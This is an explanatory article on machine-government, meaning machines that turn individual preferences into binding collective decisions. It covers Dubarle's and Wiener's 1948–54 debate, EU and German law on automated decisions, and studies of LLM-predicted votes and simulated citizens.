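# Machine-government: machines that turn individual preferences into collective decisions

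## What is machine-government, and where did the idea come from?

Machine-government is a way of making collective decisions in which a machine decides, rather than an electorate, an assembly or an official. The machine collects individual people's preferences, weighs them, and turns them into one decision that applies to all of them. The legal philosopher Paolo Capriati proposed the name in *Fictional Mechanical Minds* (2025) for a conception of government that he set beside two familiar theories of democracy. The idea is much older. At the end of 1948, when almost no electronic computers existed, the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle described a "machine à gouverner" (a governing machine) in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde*. Capriati still calls delegating public decisions to machines a distant reality.

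### Three people and a window

Capriati starts with three people in a library who disagree about whether a window should be open or shut. They could toss a coin, fight and let the strongest win, or vote, perhaps after some argument, and go with the majority. Or they could let somebody qualified decide, such as the person who sits nearest the window and knows whether insects come in when it is open.

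Each of the three people has a preference, which is a ranking or rating of the available options. If the only options are "open" and "shut", stating a preference means choosing one. If "half open" is also an option, each person has to rank the options and possibly say how strongly they feel about them. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns everyone's preferences into one collective choice or ranking. Majority voting is the most familiar example. The coin toss ignores preferences, the fight depends on strength, and the person by the window may or may not ask what the others want.

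On Capriati's account, opening or shutting the window is a means to the goal of getting the window into its best possible state, where "best" usually depends on what the people in the room prefer. A decision-making machine's objective is the standard or quantity that people set it to pursue. In a footnote, Capriati admits to a hidden assumption that the desires of the people present determine the goal. This assumption matters a lot, because a librarian might think the best state of the window is the one that keeps the books dry, whatever the readers would like, and a quite different person would then count as "qualified".

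Any of these procedures can be defended in more than one way, so Capriati separates the procedure (a "model" of government) from the reasons for it (a "conception" of government). For example, people may support voting because they think everyone ought to have a part in the decision, or because they think voters are good at finding the right answer. Machine-government is a conception because it includes a reason why the output of a preference-tallying machine should bind people, namely that the machine is rational. This is an epistemic justification, which holds that a decision-maker may decide because it tends to find the right decision. Capriati attaches four conditions to justifications of this kind, including that there is a right decision to find.

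Now suppose two of the readers let the third decide because they believe he knows about the insects. Acceptance means that they regard him as entitled to decide. Legitimacy means that he actually has the right to decide for them, which he may lack even if nobody complains, for instance because he made the insects up. If the others tell him beforehand that the choice is his, or approve afterwards of what he did, that is authorization.

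Capriati follows the sociologist Max Weber in using "legitimacy" to mean acceptance, the belief of the governed in their government. When he argues that people could "legitimize" a machine, he means that they could come to believe in it. He even says that, under certain conditions, a government that people regard as rational is also justified. But by "justification" he means the reason that moves the governed, which may be a bad one because people can be wrong about how rational their rulers are. His argument therefore doesn't establish anything about legitimacy in the stricter sense.

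### Whose rationality?

Rationality here is instrumental: an agent is rational if it uses suitable means to reach its ends. A thermostat qualifies, as Capriati points out, though nobody would call it intelligent. He also judges rationality by behaviour alone. His precedent is Alan Turing's paper of 1950, which replaced the question whether machines can think with a test of whether they could pass for human in conversation. People who accept a decision-maker on condition that it acts rationally care about what it does, he argues, and have no stake in the process inside. For a working definition he goes to the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In symbols, with h for everything the agent has perceived so far, k for its built-in knowledge and M for its performance measure, a rational agent chooses the action a that maximises

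$$E[M \mid h, k, a],$$

the value of M that it can expect from that action, given what it has perceived and what it knows.

The political choice lies entirely in what M measures. For the window, M could be the number of people who get what they voted for, or it could be the total comfort in the room. If two readers would slightly enjoy some air and the third is freezing, a machine using the first measure opens the window and a machine using the second shuts it. Both machines are rational. Russell and Norvig remark that machines have no desires of their own, so the measure starts with a designer or a user. Capriati quotes the remark but sets it aside, since how objectives come about does not matter for his purposes. That is reasonable for classifying theories, but where the objective came from is probably the first thing to ask for anyone who has to live under the machine.

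He defines a "machine" as an autonomous, non-living agent, where "autonomous" means that no human being has entirely predetermined what it does. The signs of this are that people find its behaviour hard to predict, or hard to explain afterwards. A program that merely counts ballots would probably fail this test, although in a minimal sense it turns preferences into a decision. The definition is also in some tension with another of his footnotes, where he lists transparency among the further conditions that a political decision may have to meet.

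With these pieces in hand, Capriati sorts conceptions of government by whom people assume to be rational.

If they assume it of individuals, the result is aggregative democracy. On this view, each citizen knows how to pursue his own interests better than anyone else does, or at least knows when to delegate. Preferences are fixed before politics begins, and the vote adds them up. The political theorist Jon Elster, whom Capriati follows here, likened the secret ballot to buying and selling.

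On the deliberative view of democracy, preferences can change as people talk, and rationality belongs more to the discussion than to any participant. Jürgen Habermas is the philosopher most associated with this idea. Psychologists have cast considerable doubt on the rationality of individuals, but some, notably Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, argue that habits that look like defects in a lone thinker are useful in a group. For example, a person who notices only the evidence for their own side is well equipped to make the best case for it in a debate.

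However, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that group deliberation can harden the positions people brought with them and so produce worse decisions. The next step in the argument, from groups to machines, is looser than the earlier ones, because doubts about individuals and groups do not show that a machine would be rational. Capriati claims only that nothing in particular prevents people from assuming that a machine is rational. He calls such assumptions fictional because facts do not support them, and he leaves it to empirical research whether the assumption is justified for any machine.

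The three conceptions also overlap more than the sorting suggests. The machine takes individual preferences as its input, so those who accept it still trust individuals to know what they want. And because it may transform preferences instead of adding them up, it does some of what deliberation was supposed to do. Machine-government is new in that people trust a machine to turn many preferences into one decision.

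### Neither algocracy nor dictatorship

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher used "algocracy" for governance in which algorithms collect and organise the data for decisions and help to process that data. He saw it as a threat to the legitimacy of public decisions. Capriati rejects this label for machine-government because his machine also makes the decision. Algocracy is the wider term, since it applies whether or not the algorithm makes the final decision. A welfare office whose software sorts applications for a caseworker is an algocracy but not a machine-government. The software is an advisory system, which means that its output informs a person or body that then makes the decision.

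Capriati also denies that he has a machine dictatorship in mind. He uses "deciding" to refer to the mechanism that selects and transforms human inputs, so the machine is supposed to have no programme of its own to impose. But selecting and weighing are already forms of power, as the example of the freezing reader shows, and a machine can reach very different outcomes from the same wishes. His one concrete example, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, does not settle the matter either. It uses a large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language) to draft statements for a group's approval, and a group that can still refuse the draft has something closer to an adviser than a ruler.

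### A friar reads *Cybernetics*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Cybernetics* on 22 October 1948. Dubarle, whom Mathieu Triclot (2010) describes in *La machine à gouverner* as a theologian with a passion for logic, published an article about it on 28 December, a day after *Time* magazine's article. France was early because the book had French origins. Johnson (2014), in *‘French’ Cybernetics*, traces it to a lunchtime conversation in Paris in 1947, when the publisher Enrique Freymann suggested that Wiener write it. Freymann's firm then brought it out jointly with American publishers. Wiener based the title on the Greek for "steersman" and used it to name the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He did not know that the physicist André-Marie Ampère had used the same word in French more than a century before, for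 a part of the science of government.

English readers mostly know Dubarle's article through the long passage that Wiener (1950) quoted and replied to in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. The campaign group Pièces et main d'œuvre has brought the full French text back into circulation. Its *Règne machinal* (2021) presents the article as an early step towards the codes people scanned to enter public places during the pandemic. Dubarle's argument is stranger and more careful than the group's use of it suggests.

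Before turning to the state, Dubarle spent much of the article on machines that existed or that engineers could foresee. The existing ones included devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns and calculators that filled more than a hundred square metres and worked out a shell's path in thirty seconds, a task that took a skilled person about two days. The foreseeable ones included a machine that could run a postal cheque office and one that could play decent chess. Dubarle wrote that all these machines gather information and turn it into a result, which can be either a decision or a piece of knowledge.

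Economic life and public opinion seem to show statistical regularities. A machine might therefore collect information on, for example, production and markets, and work out the most probable course of events from average human psychology and from "des mesures qu'il est possible de prendre". The English version in Wiener translates this last phrase as the quantities that one can measure. The French more naturally means the measures that a government can take, and Triclot reads it in much that way. The difference matters because a machine that works through the available policies and their likely effects is close to choosing between them, while one that takes measurements can only forecast.

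Such a machine would have to work with probabilities, as the anti-aircraft predictor already did when it estimated where a pilot who knew he was under fire would be. Dubarle thought chess machines had shown that a machine could also find the most favourable decision within certain limits. He combined prediction and choice using the theory of games, which the mathematician John von Neumann had developed for situations where several players each choose a strategy and their results depend on one another's choices. Dubarle argued that government is a game of this sort, but with a great many players, a mass of data and incomplete rules.

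If one player, the state, has the machine, it becomes the best-informed player on every particular level (Dubarle's word, *avisé*, is closer to "shrewdest") and the only supreme coordinator of all the partial decisions. It can then win by playing the game, without violence from outside it, because it can make any other player choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan.

Dubarle's machine observes people and predicts their behaviour without collecting their preferences, so it is not yet machine-government in Capriati's sense. The state has its own objective, and citizens' wishes matter only for predicting how the other players are likely to move. The two ideas are linked by the simulated citizen, a model built to predict how a particular person, or a kind of person, would answer or vote. If such models were good enough, a government could claim that its machine aggregated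 preferences even though nobody had been consulted.

### Why predictions about people do not hold still

Dubarle did not expect the machine soon, and said that this was perhaps fortunate. He saw the volume of data as one obstacle and the instability of prediction as a deeper one. In human affairs the rules of the game change over time, partly because the game creates new situations and the players react to each result. For example, a machine might shut the library window whenever it detects a cough, because this rule worked on data collected before it was introduced. Readers who want the window shut will then learn to cough.

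His own example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict President Truman's victory in the election of November 1948. It is not a very good example, because a poll can be wrong when the sample is poor or when voters make up their minds late, and neither would show that people reacted to the forecast. But the general point doesn't depend on this example, and it applies as much to a machine that asks people for their preferences as to one that guesses them.

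As far as Dubarle could judge, only two conditions could stabilise such a game. One is that most players remain unaware enough for informed players to exploit them, and perhaps to organise a way of paralysing their awareness. The other is that people are willing enough to leave things to one or a few leaders, whose arbitrary privileges keep the game steady. He called this a hard lesson of cold mathematics, but he gave no mathematics for it, and the list looks incomplete. Drivers knowingly keep to the side of the road on which everyone expects them, without deferring to a leader, because the expectation suits them. A public prediction can therefore be stable where interests coincide. Dubarle's dilemma applies where interests conflict, as they do in most of the matters governments exist to handle.

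Willingness to defer is the condition that matters most for machine-government, since it is roughly what Capriati would later describe as the belief of the governed. Dubarle feared it. He thought it might lead to a world state that would make Hobbes's Leviathan look like a pleasant joke, where deliberate injustice would be the only possible condition for the "statistical happiness" of the masses. His practical advice was only that the teams creating cybernetics should take on some serious anthropologists, and perhaps a philosopher.

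Triclot reads the article as a dystopia that also served a technical purpose. The prototype of the Manchester computer had first run in June 1948 and France had nothing comparable, so a fiction about government was one way to grasp what it would mean for machines to process information and not just calculate. Dubarle soon dropped the idea, writing in the review *Esprit* in September 1950 that the resources for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. The phrase was still in use in October 1980, when Lucien Kalfon applied "machines à gouverner" to the state's automated files on French citizens in a *Le Monde* article that Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint. He observed that it is always human beings who put the questions to such machines.

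### Wiener's answer

Wiener had made much the same observation thirty years earlier. He thought Dubarle's review penetrating, but in his revised edition of 1954 he argues that the real danger is that one person or a bloc of people will use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He considers Dubarle's machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. Political leaders might not even need the machines, he adds, because they could govern by techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had conceived them.

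Wiener thought people's variety protected them for the time being. He argued that the machine could not take into account the enormous range of probability in human affairs, so it could dominate only a society in the last stages of increasing entropy. Entropy is the physicist's measure of disorder, and Wiener pictured its final stage as a sameness in which the statistical differences between individuals have disappeared. His judgment that the machines were too crude applied to the equipment of the early 1950s and should not be relied on now. His point about variety holds up better, partly because it suggests that a government that depends on predictions has a motive to make its citizens more predictable.

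Wiener also believed that a sort of governing machine was already at work on both sides of the Cold War. He meant the theory of games, applied mechanically by a machine-like group of men, rather than a computer that made policy. He also considered bureaus, armies and corporations to be machines when they used people as cogs and levers, and he thought they would not give right answers to anyone who asked the wrong questions.

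His main complaint was that Americans had plenty of know-how but very little "know-what", the ability to determine what their purposes should be. He illustrated it with the story of the monkey's paw, in which a father wishes for money and receives it as consolation for his son's death at the factory. A decision-making machine that cannot learn is like the paw because it follows instructions completely literally. He argued that people should not let such a machine decide their conduct unless they have first examined the laws of its action and found the principles acceptable. He thought a machine that can learn is more like the djinnee in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to decide as people would have decided, or in a way they could accept.

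By that classification, the autonomous machine that Capriati requires is a djinnee. People find its behaviour hard to predict or to explain afterwards, so Wiener's precaution of examining the laws of a machine's action beforehand suits it much less than it suits the paw. About the learning machine, Wiener mainly warned that anyone who throws his responsibility onto it will find that responsibility coming back to him.

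## When does a machine decide rather than advise?

Governments that use algorithms nearly always keep a person somewhere in the process, so an official's signature is weak evidence of who decided. An official title is also weak evidence, as when Albania made the virtual assistant Diella a minister in 2025. Capriati requires the machine to make the decision itself, but he doesn't explain how to tell when it has.

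Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues (2025), in *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)*, place governments' uses of algorithms along a spectrum. Officials govern "through" algorithms when, for example, tax software applies fixed rules to standard forms under supervision. They govern "with" algorithms when a planning platform models the effects of a policy and planners deliberate over the results. The far end of the spectrum is government "by" algorithms, as when a predictive policing platform works out where patrols should go and people mostly supervise.

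This sorting of roles is useful, but it does not separate how sophisticated a machine is from how much effect its output has. Simple tax software may produce a result that binds a taxpayer before anyone has read it, while a very sophisticated policy model may have no effect on anything.

### Four criteria

Suppose the library window from the earlier example has a motor. If the machine moves the window itself, its output takes effect without any further human act. If it only displays "shut" on a screen, someone has to shut the window. But this further act matters only when the person is free to do something else. For example, an election result has no effect until an officer declares the winner, but the officer has no right to declare the loser elected.

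If a person handles a machine's output before it takes effect, that person needs the time, information and authority to change it. An official who handles 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Another may have all afternoon but see only a number, with no indication of what produced it. A third may have time and information but need a superior's permission to depart from the recommendation.

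How often reviewers change a machine's output helps show whether the machine decides or advises. If reviewers never change the output, their power to do so may exist only in the rules, but they may also leave it alone because they agree with it.

Finally, whoever sets the options limits what others can choose. If the machine offers only "open" and "shut", even readers who consider the matter carefully cannot choose "half open". Similarly, a group that can only accept or refuse the Habermas Machine's draft has less control than one that can write its own.

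Here is how the four criteria apply to three familiar procedures.

| | Opinion poll | Score that officials almost always follow | Vote-counting rule that binds by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it take effect without a further human act? | No. A government still has to adopt a policy. | Not formally. An official still signs. | Yes, apart from a declaration that the officer has no right to withhold. |
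| Can a reviewer change it? | Yes. Ministers can ignore it. | On paper. In practice it depends on workload and on what the official can see. | Only to correct the count or annul an unlawful election. |
| How often do reviewers change it? | Governments depart from polls freely. | Almost never. | Almost never, by design. |
| Who fixes the options? | The pollster and the client. | Whoever chooses the categories and cut-offs. | The candidates, and the legislators who wrote the nomination rules. |

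A poll is advisory, but a government can make it binding in practice by promising to obey the result. British law treated the 2016 referendum on EU membership as advisory, but the government had told voters that it would carry out the result, which left it little freedom to do otherwise. The Living Library, an online collection of research on governance, carries the abstract of a paper that starts from opinion polls and treats AI-assisted judgment as a way to discover what a group might agree on. The abstract warns against using such judgment to make binding decisions or to justify political outcomes after the fact.

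The vote-counting rule decides in the sense that it turns preferences into an outcome that no official may alter, although it is too predictable to be what Capriati calls a machine. People have therefore long let a mechanism settle their collective decisions. Machine-government would differ in that people could not check its result by counting again.

When a machine gives a reviewer a score, it is hard to say whether the machine is deciding or advising. It seems to decide in substance when the reviewer can't change the score, or can but defers to it anyway. The menu of options is a separate matter, because it determines how much there is to decide.

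### How far do people defer?

Polish labour offices used a score of this kind from 2014 to 2019. Software assigned each unemployed person one of three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in 0.58% of cases.

That looks like almost complete deference, but the figure can't establish it. Let B be the share of cases in which an official working alone would reach the machine's answer, and F the share in which the official's final decision matches the machine's after seeing its advice. If the advice never drives anyone away from an answer they would have given anyway, the share of disagreements that it reverses is

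$$d = \frac{F - B}{1 - B}.$$

If officials' decisions match the machine's advice 95% of the time (F), and would have matched it 90% of the time without the advice (B), the advice reverses half of the disagreements. If B is 50%, it reverses nine in ten. The override rate gives F but not B, which can only be measured by withholding the advice from some officials.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge received a risk assessment of the arrested person before deciding on release. Across nearly 1,900 cases, providing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used data from the same trial and found that the recommendations did not significantly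 improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail. The algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge, so deferring to it more would probably have made the decisions worse.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands that compared how readily people followed equivalent predictions from an algorithm and a human expert when other evidence contradicted them. The studies had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and the largest used civil servants. People did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert in any of the studies. In the 904-person study, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over discriminatory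 fraud detection in Dutch childcare benefits had made them wary.

This is only partly reassuring, because people who defer to a machine no more than to an expert may still defer a great deal, and survey participants don't have a backlog of cases to get through. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of computerised advice, many of them medical, in *Automation Bias* and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

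The evidence does not support a general claim that officials obey machines. The judge in Wisconsin had a hearing, a file and personal experience to weigh against the score, while a Polish clerk had much less, so it makes sense to measure deference for each system in the conditions where people use it. These studies tested scores and short recommendations, and a large language model that can argue for its recommendation in good prose could well have more influence.

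### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

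The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by adding a person who signs. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted some of it erased. The agency gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It maintained that it only informed its partners and that they made the actual decisions, which would make the score advice.

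The CJEU disagreed. It identified three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself the decision when the score plays such a determining role.

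The court also gave a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the logic to the applicant. The bank would have to, but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how the agency had reached the number. Like the reviewer, the bank lacked the information it needed, and the court saw that splitting a decision between two organisations could leave nobody answerable for its reasons.

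Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, pointed out that the ruling treats the score as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' reliance on it. The same number could presumably be a decision when one bank uses it and advice when another does. The court found that a bad score nearly always led to refusal, but did not say that a good one nearly always led to a loan. "Almost all cases" is also a statement about F, so a bank that studied every file and independently agreed with SCHUFA would produce the same statistic as one that never opened the files, although the bank's lack of information makes independent agreement less likely.

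Unlike Article 22, which is mainly about how a decision is made, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act is about how much the law has left to decide. As enacted in 2016, it lets an authority issue an administrative act (a binding ruling in a particular case) entirely by machine if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between lawful outcomes, such as ordering the removal of a shed built without a permit or letting it stand. It has a margin of assessment when the law relies on the authority's own judgment of the facts, as with an examiner's grade.

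The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition with permission subject to safeguards, including human review and the right to contest a decision. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a signature alone should not count as meaningful involvement. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, reported on its contacts with more than thirty employers and concluded that most did not realise they were making solely automated decisions.

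The EU is reconsidering its rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law that would have altered the structure of Article 22. The first compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a later draft, from May 2026, which includes a recital restating people's right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament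 will begin once its members have agreed on their own position, so the package has not yet changed Article 22.

### One person's case or everybody's

Section 35a lets a machine act where legislators have left nothing to choose. Machine-government would put the machine where the choosing happens.

A tax office works out what somebody owes by applying a settled rule to facts about that person, without asking what they would like to pay. The answer can be right or wrong by that rule, and the office can correct it without changing anybody else's bill. Setting the tax rate, by contrast, is a decision of collective interest, as is choosing whether a piece of land becomes a park or a car park. Such decisions settle the rule or divide a common resource. No existing rule determines the answer, and what people want becomes part of the evidence for it.

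Most automated administration deals with individual cases because programmers can write down a settled rule, auditors can check the output against it, and an office with a million similar files saves a lot of work. Collective decisions are fewer, and there is no agreed answer to check them against.

The boundary is easy to miss because collective decisions often reach people as individual letters. Suppose a town has 100 nursery places and 140 applicants. Each family receives its own decision, but giving a place to one child leaves one fewer for the others, so whoever wrote the order of priority divided a common resource. The same is true of whoever sets a cut-off score. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent individual repayment demands to welfare recipients, many of whom did not owe the money, but officials had chosen the method of calculation for everyone.

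Some machines already divide common resources. The policing platforms that Engin and colleagues describe allocate patrols among neighbourhoods, but a platform that works from crime patterns does not collect residents' preferences. Traffic lights with sensors and a pedestrian button come closer to machine-government. They collect requests to cross, weigh them by a formula that engineers chose, and divide the green time with no official involved. People accept this easily, probably because the stakes are low and a bad result lasts about a minute.

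Article 22 offers little protection when the stakes are higher, because it covers decisions with effects on the particular person whose data the machine processes, and its remedies are designed for individual cases that someone can reopen. A resident who contests a machine's bus timetable cannot get a different timetable for herself. In SCHUFA, the CJEU read Article 22 broadly on how early in a process a decision can occur, but a court would have to go further to extend that reading to rules that govern everyone.

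The GDPR applies more directly to the data such a machine would use. Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, including political opinions, with exceptions that include explicit consent and substantial public interest under a proportionate law. The regulation's definition of profiling also covers the automated use of personal data to predict someone's preferences, so it would cover a simulated citizen built to stand in for a particular person. A government could therefore need a legal basis for predicting what its citizens think, even if it never disclosed the predictions.

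## How could a machine find out what people want?

A machine has to learn people's preferences before it can turn them into a decision. At one extreme, it counts ballots and has to infer almost nothing. At the other, it asks nobody and predicts how each person would have voted. Most methods fall in between, with the machine asking people a little and inferring the rest.

### From ballots to footprints

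In a vote or a rating, people mark options on a list and the machine returns a count or an average. The result depends on an assumption about what the marks mean, since one person's 7 out of 10 for an open window may express the same comfort as another's 5. The method leaves out everyone who does not take part or is not allowed to, such as children, and every option missing from the list.

Long lists are tiring to vote on. Few people could put 67 policy proposals in order, but almost anyone can look at two of them and pick one. During Brazil's presidential election of 2022, a website called Brazucracia collected such pairwise comparisons on 67 proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, analysed 8,719 choices by 267 volunteers, or about 33 each. They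 scored each proposal by its win rate,

$$W_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j (w_{ij} + w_{ji})},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times people chose proposal i over proposal j. A proposal that won 30 of the 40 comparisons it appeared in has a win rate of 75%. There are 2,211 possible pairs, so each volunteer saw very few of them, and the scores describe the group much better than they describe anybody in it. Brazucracia also missed everyone who never visited the site, and its volunteers included more liberals than conservatives.

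In both methods somebody else draws up the list, but Polis, an open-source platform that Taiwan used in 2015 to consult the public about Uber, lets participants write it themselves. People submit short statements, and others answer "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The software puts the answers in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It then groups people with similar rows and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them. This grouping uses only the votes, not the text of the statements. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the table has many gaps. A language model could use the text as well, but it would have to interpret what each writer meant. Asking people to write statements also favours those who write easily, and statements submitted late have less time to collect votes.

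A machine can guess what people want without asking them, from records of what they bought, what they clicked on or where they travelled. But the same behaviour can have different causes. A reader in the library who puts on a coat may want the window shut, or may be about to leave. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a method that turns behavioural data into a written profile of a person, which a language model uses to answer survey questions. The evaluation compares the answers with those of whole demographic groups, so it cannot show whether a profile fits the person it came from. Behavioural records also mostly miss people who pay in cash, share a phone or stay offline.

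### A predicted vote, step by step

A machine can predict a person's vote from choices that person has actually made. Computer scientists call an early version of this "virtual democracy". Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, developed it for a self-driving car that has lost its brakes and must hit somebody.

First, the machine gathers a person's choices between pairs of options and describes each option by a list of features, x. It then fits a list of weights β, one for each feature, that makes those past choices as probable as possible. In this model, the probability that the person prefers option x to option z is

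$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference in score into a probability and gives 50% when the difference is zero. Finally, the machine applies the weights to options that the person has never seen.

Suppose a town is deciding how to use a piece of land, and a machine infers from one resident's past choices that she gives a weight of 1 to each hectare of park and 0.2 to every ten parking spaces. Plan A has two hectares of park and ten parking spaces, so it scores 2.2. Plan B has one hectare and forty spaces, so it scores 1.8. The difference of 0.4 gives a 66% chance that she would choose plan A. The machine casts her vote for A, does the same for everybody else, and combines the votes, and she may never learn that the town was making a decision.

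Which features a model includes matters as much as how it is fitted to people's past choices. If a person would oppose a plan because it means felling an old oak, and nobody listed trees as a feature, the model can't learn this from any number of past choices.

Noothigattu and colleagues fitted models for 1,303,778 visitors to Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a car should spare. Each visitor had made only about 14 comparisons. In a simulation with 20 invented voters whose true preferences the researchers knew, the machine found the right collective winner among five options 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100.

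A car has no time to run a million models, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights into a single model. It made the same choice between two options as the individual models in 98.2% of cases. This number measures only agreement between the models, not the accuracy of the predicted votes. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way of knowing what the real voters would have chosen. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) has separate models vote instead of averaging them, out of concern for fairness.

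*Generative Social Choice* (2023) lists kidney exchange and food donation as other early uses of virtual democracy and notes that all these systems predicted preferences over a fixed set of options. The food project is the more informative because the researchers could check back with the participants. It took place at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations built models of their own views about who should get each donation.

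Of 23 participants, 15 completed all the sessions. Each began by answering 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation, given details such as the travel time and the local poverty rate. The researchers used the answers to train a model of how much weight each person gave each detail. Participants also wrote their own scoring rules by hand. The researchers then tested the models and the handwritten rules on 50 new comparisons. Among the 14 people with results, the models matched between 56% and 94% of a person's answers, with an average of about 83%. The handwritten rules averaged about 78%, and random guessing would average 50%. One participant's model matched only 56% of her answers, while her handwritten rule matched 80%.

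The people who eat the food took no part, so pantry staff represented them. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew little about how the service worked and that the charity did not have their contact details. The system was advisory, and a member of staff picked the recipient from the twelve organisations that the models ranked highest.

### Augmented democracy and the Brazilian test

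In a 2018 talk, César Hidalgo, one of the researchers behind the Brazilian study, proposed extending predicted votes to politics in general. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes his idea, augmented democracy, as a form of participation between representative and direct democracy. Citizens who have no time to study hundreds of proposals would each have a software agent that knows their views and might vote on their behalf. Each agent would act for one citizen, unlike a single artificial politician that supposedly takes everyone's views into account.

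Gudiño and colleagues used the Brazucracia data to test how well language models could predict people's preferences. They trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half. For each new person, a model received characteristics such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation, but none of the person's own choices. In the main test, the models therefore predicted what a type of person would choose. This is easier to arrange than Hidalgo's personal agent, but probably less accurate.

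The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 76.68% of individual choices correctly, and the next three about 70%. The baseline was a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons, grouped by the voter's politics and the source of the proposal. When left-wing participants chose a proposal from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%.

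The bundle rule is easy to beat, though. The same 67 proposals appeared in both halves of the data, so a model could learn that some of them are popular with nearly everybody without learning anything about a particular voter. A better test of whether the models represent individuals would be to compare them with a rule that always picks the more popular of two proposals. In some cases, the models also gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

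All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and graduates better than non-graduates, even after the researchers balanced the numbers in each group. Gudiño and colleagues do not report accuracy by ethnicity, but they warn that language models may poorly represent groups, such as remote indigenous communities, that write little of the text the models learn from. They also cite work by Santurkar and colleagues in which language models more accurately reproduced the views of people with less than a high-school education, so the direction of the bias may vary by model.

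A language model's predictions improved estimates of the whole group's preferences more when the sample was small. The researchers compared the win rates among 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, with those among all 267. The squared correlation (R²), which is 100% when the two sets of win rates line up perfectly, was about 30%. It rose to about 75% after a model trained on the sample added predicted choices for some of the other volunteers. With a quarter of the volunteers in the sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. Predictions that also used a person's own earlier choices helped even more. The method is useful for a town that can afford to interview only a few residents, but the 267 volunteers are not a representative sample of Brazil, and the researchers do not claim that they are.

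### How accurate are simulated citizens?

The Brazilian study used small models that are now several generations old. More recent work on simulated citizens has used better models and often much more information about each person.

The best-known result comes from Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people and built an agent from each interview. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The agents therefore matched fewer than 85% of the answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, an agent with this score matches 68%. Allowing for people's inconsistency is reasonable when judging a model, but a government that used the agents to vote would still cast the votes they got wrong.

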